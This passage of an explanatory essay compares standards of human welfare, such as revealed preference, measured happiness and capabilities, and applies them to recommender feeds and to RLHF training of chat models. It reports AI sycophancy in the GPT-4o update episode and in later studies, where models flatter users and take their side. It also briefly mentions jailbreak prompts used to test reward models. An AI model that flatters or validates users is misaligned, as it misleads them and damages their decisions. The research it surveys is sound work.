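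A hedonist can avoid the problem by asking which feed makes the woman feel better over her life, but a desire theorist can't avoid it so easily. We might ask whether she would have agreed to the change in her tastes if she had known how it would come about. That would at least distinguish the piano lessons from a trick, but she would have to answer with the tastes she has when we ask her. More data on her clicks won't help either, because each click reflects her tastes at that moment.

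### Learning from comparisons

Developers of AI chat models use people's choices as a training target. A chat model starts out as a program that predicts text. To make it more useful, developers show people pairs of answers to the same question and ask which is better. They use these choices to train a second program, called a reward model, to score answers. They then adjust the chat model to produce answers with higher scores. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

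The reward model usually assumes that people choose with random errors, as did the model that misclassified lapses as preferences in the Amsterdam snack experiment. The chance of picking an answer is then proportional to the exponential of its score. If people choose answer A over answer B 80% of the time, A's score is about 1.4 higher than B's, because A wins four times as often and *e*^1.4 is about 4. The gap reflects only how often people chose A, not how much better A is. It could arise because everybody slightly prefers A and sometimes picks B by accident, or because 80% of people slightly prefer A while the other 20% badly need B. Developers could learn something about the strength of one person's preference by asking the same question repeatedly and checking how consistent the answers were. In practice they pool verdicts from many people, who may make only a few comparisons each.

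Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises school students about college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for their studies. Suppose that mentioning the grants wastes the time of 80 students, a loss of 1 unit each, and benefits 20 others by 50 units each. Students prefer the answer without the grants in 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave them out. The students are 920 units worse off in total than if it had mentioned them. This is the same mistake the town made when it voted for the lorries, except that the students do not know their choices are being counted as votes.

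Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model in effect ranks answers by Borda count, which is how often each would beat another answer picked at random. An answer's rank can therefore depend on which other answers it was compared with, just as two voters' opinion of the car park decided whether the park or the library won. People who know this also have a reason to misreport their preferences.

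This doesn't always do harm. If people's disagreements resemble random noise of about the same size for every answer, the reward model ranks the answers in the same order as their average benefit. Otherwise the model can get the order wrong, even when the majority prefers the more beneficial answer in every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no fixed procedure can always recover the right order from such comparisons, however many there are.

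They found a practical problem in a widely used dataset. People had picked the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half, but the reward model's training data didn't show which was which. The researchers tested the model on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained on all the comparisons scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time, compared with 4% for one trained only on the comparisons about harm. The researchers then trained a model to predict a range of scores for each answer, and judged answers by the bottom of the range. This model rated the harmful answer higher 13% of the time, and was nearly as good at recognising helpful answers (66% correct, compared with 68%).

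### How much welfare can comparisons lose?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) applies the idea of distortion to chat models. It assumes that people are more likely to pick the better answer the more it matters to them. That makes comparisons more informative than ballots, but how often people pick the better answer doesn't rise in proportion to what they would gain from it. Suppose someone who would gain 1 unit from the better answer picks it 99% of the time, while someone who would gain 0.1 picks it 62% of the time. The first person has ten times as much at stake, but their rate is only about four times as far above 50%.

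Now suppose that 20% of people would gain 1 from answer A and nothing from any other answer, while 80% would gain 0.1 from any answer except A. Then A wins about half of its comparisons (0.2 × 99% + 0.8 × 38%), and so does every other answer. Yet A is worth 0.2 to the average person, and each of the others is worth 0.08. A developer with unlimited comparisons of this kind could not tell which answer was two and a half times as good as the rest.

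If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a ratio lower than

(β/2) × (1 + *e*^−β) / (1 − *e*^−β),

where β measures how reliably people pick what is better for them. In the example β is 5, and the formula gives about 2.5. The limit rises with β. That may seem backwards, but if people always pick the better answer, even when they hardly care, their choices contain no information about how much they care.

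Standard RLHF can do worse than this. When β is large, its worst case is at least about twice the limit, and it can be far worse still when developers restrict how much training may change the chat model, as they usually do. The restricted model may have to choose between two answers that people rarely compared with each other. The reward model scores these answers mainly from comparisons with other answers, so it can rank the two in the wrong order. An alternative called Nash learning does as well as any method can. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat on average, much like the lotteries that perform best in voting theory.

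These are worst cases. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) tested the theory on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. Even in the group that fared worst, the best single choice was on average only 1.28 times as good as what Nash learning picked. When they let the system serve different coffees to different groups, the figure fell to 1.08. A chatbot with information about its users can also tailor its answers, so it could tell low-income students about grants without boring everyone else. Tailoring isn't possible when one decision has to apply to everybody. Disagreements about coffee are also probably milder than those about medical or political advice.

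*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under some simplifying assumptions, a model trained on pooled comparisons affects people's welfare exactly as if it answered each question by picking a rater at random and doing what that person would choose. In the college example, the chatbot would mention the grants a fifth of the time, and low-income students would do worse than if it had tossed a coin. If developers fully maximised the model's score, it would never mention the grants.

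Wojtowicz and colleagues also estimated the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers. Both pooled training and maximising total welfare left some of these people worse off than if the model had chosen between answers at random. The researchers propose maximising total welfare while letting nobody's welfare fall below a set floor. In effect, this gives extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. The floor lowered average welfare, mostly because accommodating a small number of people's tastes greatly reduced the welfare of others. The worst case, in which a small group cares intensely and nearly everyone else weakly wants the opposite, did not arise in their data.

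### The chatbot that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and three days later began withdrawing it. The new version showed what researchers call sycophancy. It flattered people and, by OpenAI's account, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) that, among other changes, it had begun to reward the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up and penalise it for those they marked with a thumbs-down. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It added that the model's memory of past conversations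 could also make flattery worse in some cases. The thumbs data therefore probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

Before OpenAI released the update, some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But the company had no test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. A person who gives a thumbs-up has just read the answer, so the rating records their first impression. If they asked whether to quit their job, they can't yet know whether the advice was good.

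OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to consider blocking a release because of a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to its testers' impressions. Each change makes the company less dependent on what users choose.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how training on ratings can turn a slight tendency to flatter into a strong one. This happens when flattering answers are more common among a model's highest-scoring answers than among its answers in general. Suppose 30 in every 100 answers agree with a user's mistake, but 5 of the 10 highest-scoring ones do. Training the model to write more answers like those ten will make it agree with mistakes about half the time. If only 2 of the 10 had agreed, the same training would have reduced the problem.

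Human ratings may not be the only cause of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that one team found sycophancy in models before any training on ratings, although somebody who repeated the test on OpenAI's early models found none. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that models give too much weight to any claim they are shown. When a user and an outside source supported different wrong answers, models gave the source's answer more often. That is hard to explain if models have only learned to please the user, but ratings could still make the tendency worse.

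Language models still flatter users. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* describes a comparison in which 11 models protected users' self-image more than people did, by 45 percentage points on average, and supported whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48% of cases. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) found excessive praise in 54% of GPT-5.4's answers about moral questions and 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's, although the latter rarely overpraised people's answers in economics or chemistry. Excessive praise seems to be most common where nobody can check whether the user deserves it.

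The effect of flattery on people's decisions is less clear. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people a series of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. People first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot before making it. About 62% of the arguments the chatbot raised supported the user's leaning, so it was clearly sycophantic. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together than those who had no chat, by 0.22 standard deviations. More than four-fifths of surveyed experts had predicted that they would move apart. The chatbot probably still told people things they hadn't considered, and people probably allowed for some flattery.

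When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the chatbot to flatter more, 77% of its arguments supported the user, and the two sides no longer moved noticeably closer. Users found this version slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were a little less likely to choose it again. The researchers also tested 102 other models and found that all were sycophantic, but with no upward trend since 2024. They suggest that companies may already be supplying about as much flattery as users like.

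If that is right, users' choices limit flattery, which is some comfort to people who trust the market. But the amount users like best may not be best for them. In the experiment, the ordinary chatbot brought people closer together than the more flattering one did, and an even less flattering one might have brought them closer still. The 30 tasks were also short, low-stakes decisions. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night about a failing marriage has more reason to want agreement, and may take much longer to find out whether the advice was bad.

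## What other standards of welfare could correct or replace choice?

A company can judge how much flattery is good for its users only if it has a standard of welfare that can differ from what they choose. Ranking feeds by stated preference, taxing harmful goods and pricing votes all change how much a choice counts, but none of them defines what makes a person better off.

One case helps compare the standards that economists and philosophers have proposed. On most weeknights, Leo decides over dinner to be asleep by eleven. At eleven he opens a feed of short videos, and at two he is still watching. The next morning he is tired and wishes he had gone to bed earlier.

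Leo preferred sleep at dinner, videos at eleven and, looking back, sleep again. Khosrowi and Beck argue that most research on recommender systems has no explicit and coherent theory of which preferences bear on welfare, and relies on economic ideas that decades of work in the behavioural sciences and philosophy have contradicted. They also question whether the systems have genuine information about such preferences. If Khosrowi and Beck are right, an engineer can't justify Leo's feed by saying it gave him what he wanted until someone explains which of his wants should count.

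### Choices that never conflict

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) try to keep as much of revealed preference as they can. Under their rule, option A is better for a person than option B if the person never chooses B when A is available. This must hold even when the situation changes in ways that should not matter to an outsider judging the result, such as the time of the decision, the default, or a number that someone has just mentioned. They call these details ancillary conditions.

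The rule can't rank options in a circle, however erratic a person's choices are. Suppose it ranked the park above the library, the library above the car park, and the car park above the park. If we offered Ann all three, she would have to choose one. But the rule ranks one option below another only if she never chooses it when the other is available, so she couldn't choose any of the three, which is a contradiction. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any other rule either makes fewer distinctions or sometimes overrules a choice the person made.

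The rule often gives only a partial answer. Suppose a woman would pay at most $10 for a bottle of wine after thinking of a low number, and at most $25 after thinking of a high one. Buying it for $8 makes her better off, because she would do so after either number, and buying it for $30 makes her worse off. At $15, the rule ranks neither buying nor refusing above the other. If the number had no effect on her, the rule would give the same answer as ordinary revealed preference at every price.

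At dinner, Leo would choose sleep if he could lock his phone in advance, but at eleven he chooses videos, so the rule doesn't rank either option above the other unless someone decides that one of his choices doesn't count. The rule can still support some improvements. If Leo would never choose the same videos with twice as many adverts, removing adverts is good for him.

Bernheim and Rangel allow such exclusions and describe how people might argue for them. One person might discard the choice Leo makes at eleven, because temptation is distorting his judgement. Another might discard the choice he makes at dinner, because people properly appreciate a pleasure only when it is in front of them. Leo's choices can't resolve this dispute. Asking him beforehand which choice should count can't resolve it either, because his answer would be another choice made away from the temptation.

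Bernheim and Rangel think the best reason for discarding a choice is that the person misunderstood the options. American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, and cars coming from the right hit them. Nobody infers from their choice to step out that they wanted to be hit. Psychologists or neuroscientists may be able to detect less obvious failures of attention, memory or forecasting. Bernheim and Rangel would use this evidence only to decide which choices to discard, and would still judge welfare by the choices that remain.

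By this test, there is good reason to discard Leo's late-night choices if he says he lost track of time, because his attention failed. But if he says he knew how late it was and how tired he would be, his choices still count, even though he regrets them.

Bernheim and Rangel also consider discarding choices that people make step by step and keeping those that settle a whole matter at once. Late at night, Leo repeatedly decides to watch one more video, whereas his plan at dinner covers the whole evening. But he could make a plan for the whole night at eleven. If he overweights the present, as many people in the Amsterdam snack experiment seemed to, that plan would favour the videos. In Bernheim and Rangel's model of a consumer with this bias, the plan made at the outset is the best one, so which of Leo's plans is best depends on when an analyst thinks his evening begins.

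*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) objects that economists who exclude some choices when measuring welfare rely on judgements about what is good for people, which preferences can't supply. Bernheim and Rangel might accept much of this, since they ask only that economists state such judgements openly and defend them with evidence where they can.

### Choices free of error

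Many behavioural economists try to work out what a person would have chosen if they had made no mistakes. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised the "nudge", a change in how options are presented that steers people without removing any. They describe bad decisions as those that people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. To apply their standard, we would imagine Leo with all four and ask when he would put down his phone.

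Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt that such questions always have an answer. They imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but none of his limitations. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much good the fruit would do him. But there may be no correct way to weigh enjoyment against health. If so, SuperReasoner makes no error by taking whichever is more prominent, as Joe does.

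A flawless Leo would have the same difficulty. He would know how amusing the videos were and how tired they would make him, but he would still have to decide how much amusement was worth a tired morning, and he might decide differently at dinner and at eleven at night. Complete self-control would help him keep to a plan, but it settles his case only if we assume that his plan at dinner was the right one.

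Infante and colleagues think this approach assumes a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that nobody has explained this inner agent's preferences. They discuss an experiment in which students who had been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Being told that the mug is already yours is a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but that doesn't establish whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

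They accept that some mistakes are clear. A household makes one when confusing tariffs lead it to pay more for the same electricity, since hardly anyone prefers a bigger bill for an identical product. Leo's case is harder because he gets three hours of entertainment in exchange for his lost sleep.

A person's choices may also reflect no underlying objective. Bernheim (2008) points out in *Behavioral Welfare Economics* that someone who chooses by working through a checklist can be perfectly consistent without pursuing one.

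*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the search for error-free preferences without assuming a psychologically implausible inner agent. It appeals instead to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how a perfect reasoner would have arrived at them. However, Leo's preferences would fit together whether he wanted sleep at both times or videos at both, so we can't tell from consistency alone which correction to make.

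### Opportunity

In *The opportunity criterion* (2004), the economist Robert Sugden, one of the critics of the inner agent, proposed judging economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people, whether or not their preferences are coherent. Each person should be able to satisfy whatever preferences they want to act on when the time comes, so Sugden would stop asking what Leo really prefers. Sugden's ideal is a "responsible agent", who regards his future wants as his own even if he can't predict them or would like them to be different.

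By this standard, Leo is doing well, because at eleven he can either sleep or watch videos. A lock he couldn't undo would take away one of these opportunities. In Sugden's formal analysis, the opportunity to restrict one's own future options has no value.

Christian Schubert objects that people often want to bind themselves. Sugden replies, in *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, that a competitive market will sell locks to people who want them, but will also sell ways to get round the locks. For Leo's lock to hold, a government might therefore have to ban a purchase that Leo would want to make at eleven. Sugden concedes that some people want outside constraints, for instance against impulses to consume addictive products, and that his criterion may need amending for them. But he considers these cases exceptional.

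That seems right for groceries, since most people would choose a well-stocked supermarket over a shop that protects them from temptation. It seems less likely for phones, because when Allcott, Gentzkow and Song offered people time limits, most chose to use them. *Taking psychology seriously* calls Sugden's proposal a step in the right direction but argues that it doesn't make enough use of what psychologists have learned. A list of Leo's options doesn't show whether he feels in control of which one he takes.

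### Measured happiness

Researchers could measure how people feel instead of interpreting their choices. In 1997, Daniel Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin set out conditions under which we can add up a person's moment-to-moment feelings, with longer-lasting feelings counting for more.

Suppose Leo rates his mood on a scale from −10 to 10, and we count sleep as 0. He rates his three hours of videos at 3, 2 and 1, a total of 6. The next day, tiredness lowers his mood by half a point in each of his 16 waking hours, a loss of 8. Going to bed would have left him better off by 2. But if tiredness lowered his mood by only a quarter of a point, the loss would be 4, and staying up would have been good for him despite his regret.

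This standard gives an answer without requiring us to choose between what Leo wanted at dinner and what he wanted at eleven. It also gives us reason to be cautious about his regret, because people remember experiences inaccurately. In an experiment that Kahneman and colleagues published in 1993, people held a hand in painfully cold water for a minute. In another trial, they did the same but kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water became slightly less cold. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, which involved more pain overall but ended less painfully. Leo's night ended in exhaustion, so he may remember its first hour as worse than it was.

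The main objection to measuring welfare by mood is that people adapt to bad conditions. In 2005 Jason Riis and colleagues asked kidney patients on dialysis to report their moods at random moments for a week, and found that they were about as happy as healthy people. A measure that used only mood would show little benefit from curing them, though many patients wait years for a transplant. Leo may also get used to being tired. Hans Van Dongen and colleagues reported in 2003 that healthy adults restricted to six hours in bed for two weeks did steadily worse on tests of attention but said they felt only slightly sleepy. Leo's mood reports could therefore improve while he becomes a more dangerous driver.

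Researchers can avoid constant mood reports by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives, but the answers depend on what people are thinking about at the time. Infante and colleagues mention this as a reason not to assume that happiness data will reveal "true" preferences. Leo may judge his whole life more harshly if a survey begins with questions about sleep than if it begins with questions about friends.

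### Capabilities

Sen and Nussbaum would ask what Leo is able to do and be. A government might apply their approach by listing the capabilities that matter, setting a minimum for each, and finding out who falls below it. The approach distinguishes a man who is fasting from one who is starving, though both go without food. Similarly, Leo and someone kept awake by lorries may both sleep for five hours, but only Leo could have slept for eight.

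A capability survey would therefore usually find more cause for concern on the noisy street than in Leo's bedroom. It could also find a problem in the life of Jayamma, the brick carrier who did not protest against her lower pay, because its results don't depend on whether people are satisfied. But if Leo can't stop watching once he has started, perhaps he isn't able to get a full night's sleep. To find out, we would have to know whether he can't stop or doesn't want to, and his behaviour may look the same in both cases.

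Someone also has to decide which capabilities count. Nussbaum proposed ten central ones, including bodily health and play. Leo's late nights put these two in conflict, and she does not allow plenty of one to make up for too little of the other. On her account, a government should protect both, but this doesn't determine how Leo should spend his evening. Sen has declined to endorse a fixed list and would leave the selection to public discussion. This gives philosophers less influence, but people with little power may be absent from the discussion or may have learned not to ask for much.

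### Choices that express values

Edelman would still use choices, but would give more weight to those that express a person's values, which he calls meaningful choices. He wants to know what someone was looking for before they chose, since people who choose the same thing may have been looking for different things.

The procedure is an interview in which the interviewer asks what the person paid attention to and whether it mattered only as a means to something else. One test is whether the person would hand the task to a clone. Someone who watches the road only to avoid crashing would gladly do so, but someone who is honest with friends because honesty is part of friendship would want to be honest himself, so honesty is one of his values. The interviewer then asks which other options the person considered, to check whether the value guided the search.

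In Edelman's example, Janet takes a miserable job and says she believes in taking responsibility for her family. If that value guided her, she should be able to describe different ways of doing so that she considered. If she was desperately looking for any job that would feed her children, the choice mostly reveals a bad situation, and Edelman would count it differently.

Leo might say he opens the feed because he cares about keeping up with friends. If so, he should remember looking for their posts or thinking of calling one of them. If he just accepted each video that appeared, his three hours on the feed would not count as a meaningful choice. But they would not count as a mistake either, because someone may want an idle evening without being able to give an impressive reason for it.

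Edelman admits that his method requires people to be more introspective and articulate than revealed preference does, and that its results are much harder to verify. He doesn't claim that such interviews could collect data on the scale that recommender systems need. The method could also disadvantage people like Janet if an institution discounted choices made under pressure without doing anything about the pressure. Edelman suggests asking such people whether they wish their situation had been different, but he isn't sure how a measure of welfare should include their answers.

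*Full-Stack Alignment*, which Edelman wrote with a large group of researchers, extends this approach to AI systems and institutions. The group proposes "thick models of value", structured records of what people care about and why. In an ordinary preference ranking, a woman who puts her career before her relationships looks the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to social pressure. A thick model would distinguish these cases. The researchers compare it to a grammar because it constrains how people can express a value without dictating which values they hold.

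In a study by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues, a language model interviewed people about difficult questions, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some people began with an instruction like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible", but after reflection they attended to considerations such as whether she could talk to trusted mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged which values were wiser to follow in a given situation, and the researchers combined these judgements to find the values that participants as a group considered wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win. That is encouraging for a method of settling disputes, but it doesn't show that people live by the values they expressed to a chatbot.

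Edelman and colleagues also suggest that an intermediary could bargain with companies on behalf of thousands of users, and pay each company according to how much its service helped users flourish by their own values. Leo's feed would then earn more if it kept him in touch with friends than if it kept him awake. But the company would have a reason to raise its flourishing score by any available means, so Goodhart's law applies here too. Edelman and colleagues list resistance to manipulation as an open problem, along with how to tell whether an AI system is helping someone think about their values or subtly steering them. They describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few existing implementations.

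### Standards for the system

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role instead of trying to satisfy preferences. They accept that preferences can work as a target for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are willing to trade quality against cost. But over months or years, people's preferences change, conflict and adapt to poor conditions, so satisfying those preferences isn't enough to serve someone.

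One proposed standard for a general-purpose assistant is the ideal of a good assistant. When a choice is hard, a good assistant helps the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It respects the values behind a person's immediate requests, lets those values develop without manipulation, and refuses to harm others.

At eleven, a good assistant could remind Leo of what he said at dinner. If he wanted to keep watching, it might tell him how late he had stayed up that week and let him decide. It would not search for the videos he found hardest to stop watching. We could judge the assistant's conduct without knowing whether Leo was better off in bed.

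Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that developers partly work this way already. People who compare chatbot answers during training usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would personally want it. The developers call these judgments human preferences, but the raters are applying a standard someone gave them.

It is difficult to agree on a system's role. Keeping Leo watching until two may look like a success if a feed's job is to entertain him, but it would be a failure if the feed is meant to be his assistant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its norms. For a feed, that would include users, advertisers, video makers and the company, which has by far the most control over what happens if they disagree.

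*Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) proposes recommenders that work from goals people state in ordinary language. Leo could ask not to be shown anything gripping after eleven. But at eleven he could ask for the opposite, and the designers would still have to decide which request the software should follow.

### Who may overrule Leo?

Paternalism means interfering with people for their own good without their consent. Any standard by which Leo's own choice can make him worse off could encourage someone to interfere. Thoma (2020) observes that traditional welfare economics could claim some humility about what is good for other people. Economists who replace choice with another standard lose some of this protection against paternalism.

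Bernheim gives three reasons for deferring to people's choices: choices may be good evidence of well-being, a general policy of deference may lead to better government, and choosing may matter in itself. Leo's regret weakens only the first reason. A government with the power to decide when adults should put down their phones might use it badly, and Leo may value running his own life even when he runs it poorly. So we can believe he would be better off asleep and still think nobody should lock his phone. Hausman similarly supports correcting preferences for mistakes when measuring welfare but has serious reservations about using nudges as policy.

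Thaler and Sunstein reply that some steering is unavoidable. A cafeteria manager has to put something at the front of the counter, and if customers' choices depend on the display, she can't simply give them what they would have chosen anyway. Similarly, a feed company has to decide whether the next video starts automatically. This is a good answer to anyone who calls autoplay neutral, but it doesn't show that the company knows what is good for Leo or support removing options.

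Calling a choice a mistake can also disguise paternalism. Infante and colleagues give the example of a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate because the parent believes this is good for the child. The child isn't mistaken about wanting chocolate or enjoying it. A company that says it is only correcting Leo's errors may also be judging what is good for him, without admitting it.

The standards also differ in what data they require, how people could game them, and who makes the decisions that others might dispute.

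| Standard | Data needed | How someone could game it | Who makes the disputed decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that never conflict | Choices under many conditions | Get inconvenient choices classed as suspect | Whoever excludes choices |
| Error-free choices | Choices and a theory of error | Describe unwelcome choices as mistakes | Whoever defines an error |
| Opportunity | The options open to each person | Offer options that are hard to find or use | Whoever decides what counts as an option |
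| Measured happiness | Frequent reports of mood | Ask people at their happiest moments | Whoever designs the scale |
| Capabilities | Surveys of what people can do | Count a right on paper as a real ability | Whoever draws up the list |
| Meaningful choice | Long interviews | Give admirable answers | Whoever interprets the interviews |
| Norms for a role | Records of what the system did | Follow the letter of a norm but not its purpose | Whoever negotiates the norms |

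Users, like companies, can game a standard. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) warns that people may misrepresent their beliefs to get recommendations they prefer. It also argues that no method of ethics is neutral or comes entirely from the people it affects. Even if users voted on how their feeds should work, someone would have to decide what to put on the ballot, so designers can't avoid responsibility by holding a vote.

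A company could learn the most about Leo from mood reports and interviews, but these depend on his cooperation and become less trustworthy once anyone's income depends on the answers. An outside auditor could more easily check whether the app lets him set a bedtime, whether it keeps to the setting, and whether it shows him more gripping videos when he tries to leave. These checks could expose a company that made it hard for him to act on his own plans, and the auditor would not have to decide how he should spend his evenings. The checks would not, however, measure how well his life is going.

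A bedtime that Leo sets for himself raises fewer worries about paternalism than one that a company or government imposes. Suppose he can lift the limit at eleven, but only after waiting ten minutes. He can still watch videos or go to bed, and nobody else has to decide whether the videos are worth a tired morning. The delay still favours the plan he made at dinner over his wish to watch now, but he loses ten minutes if the plan was wrong.
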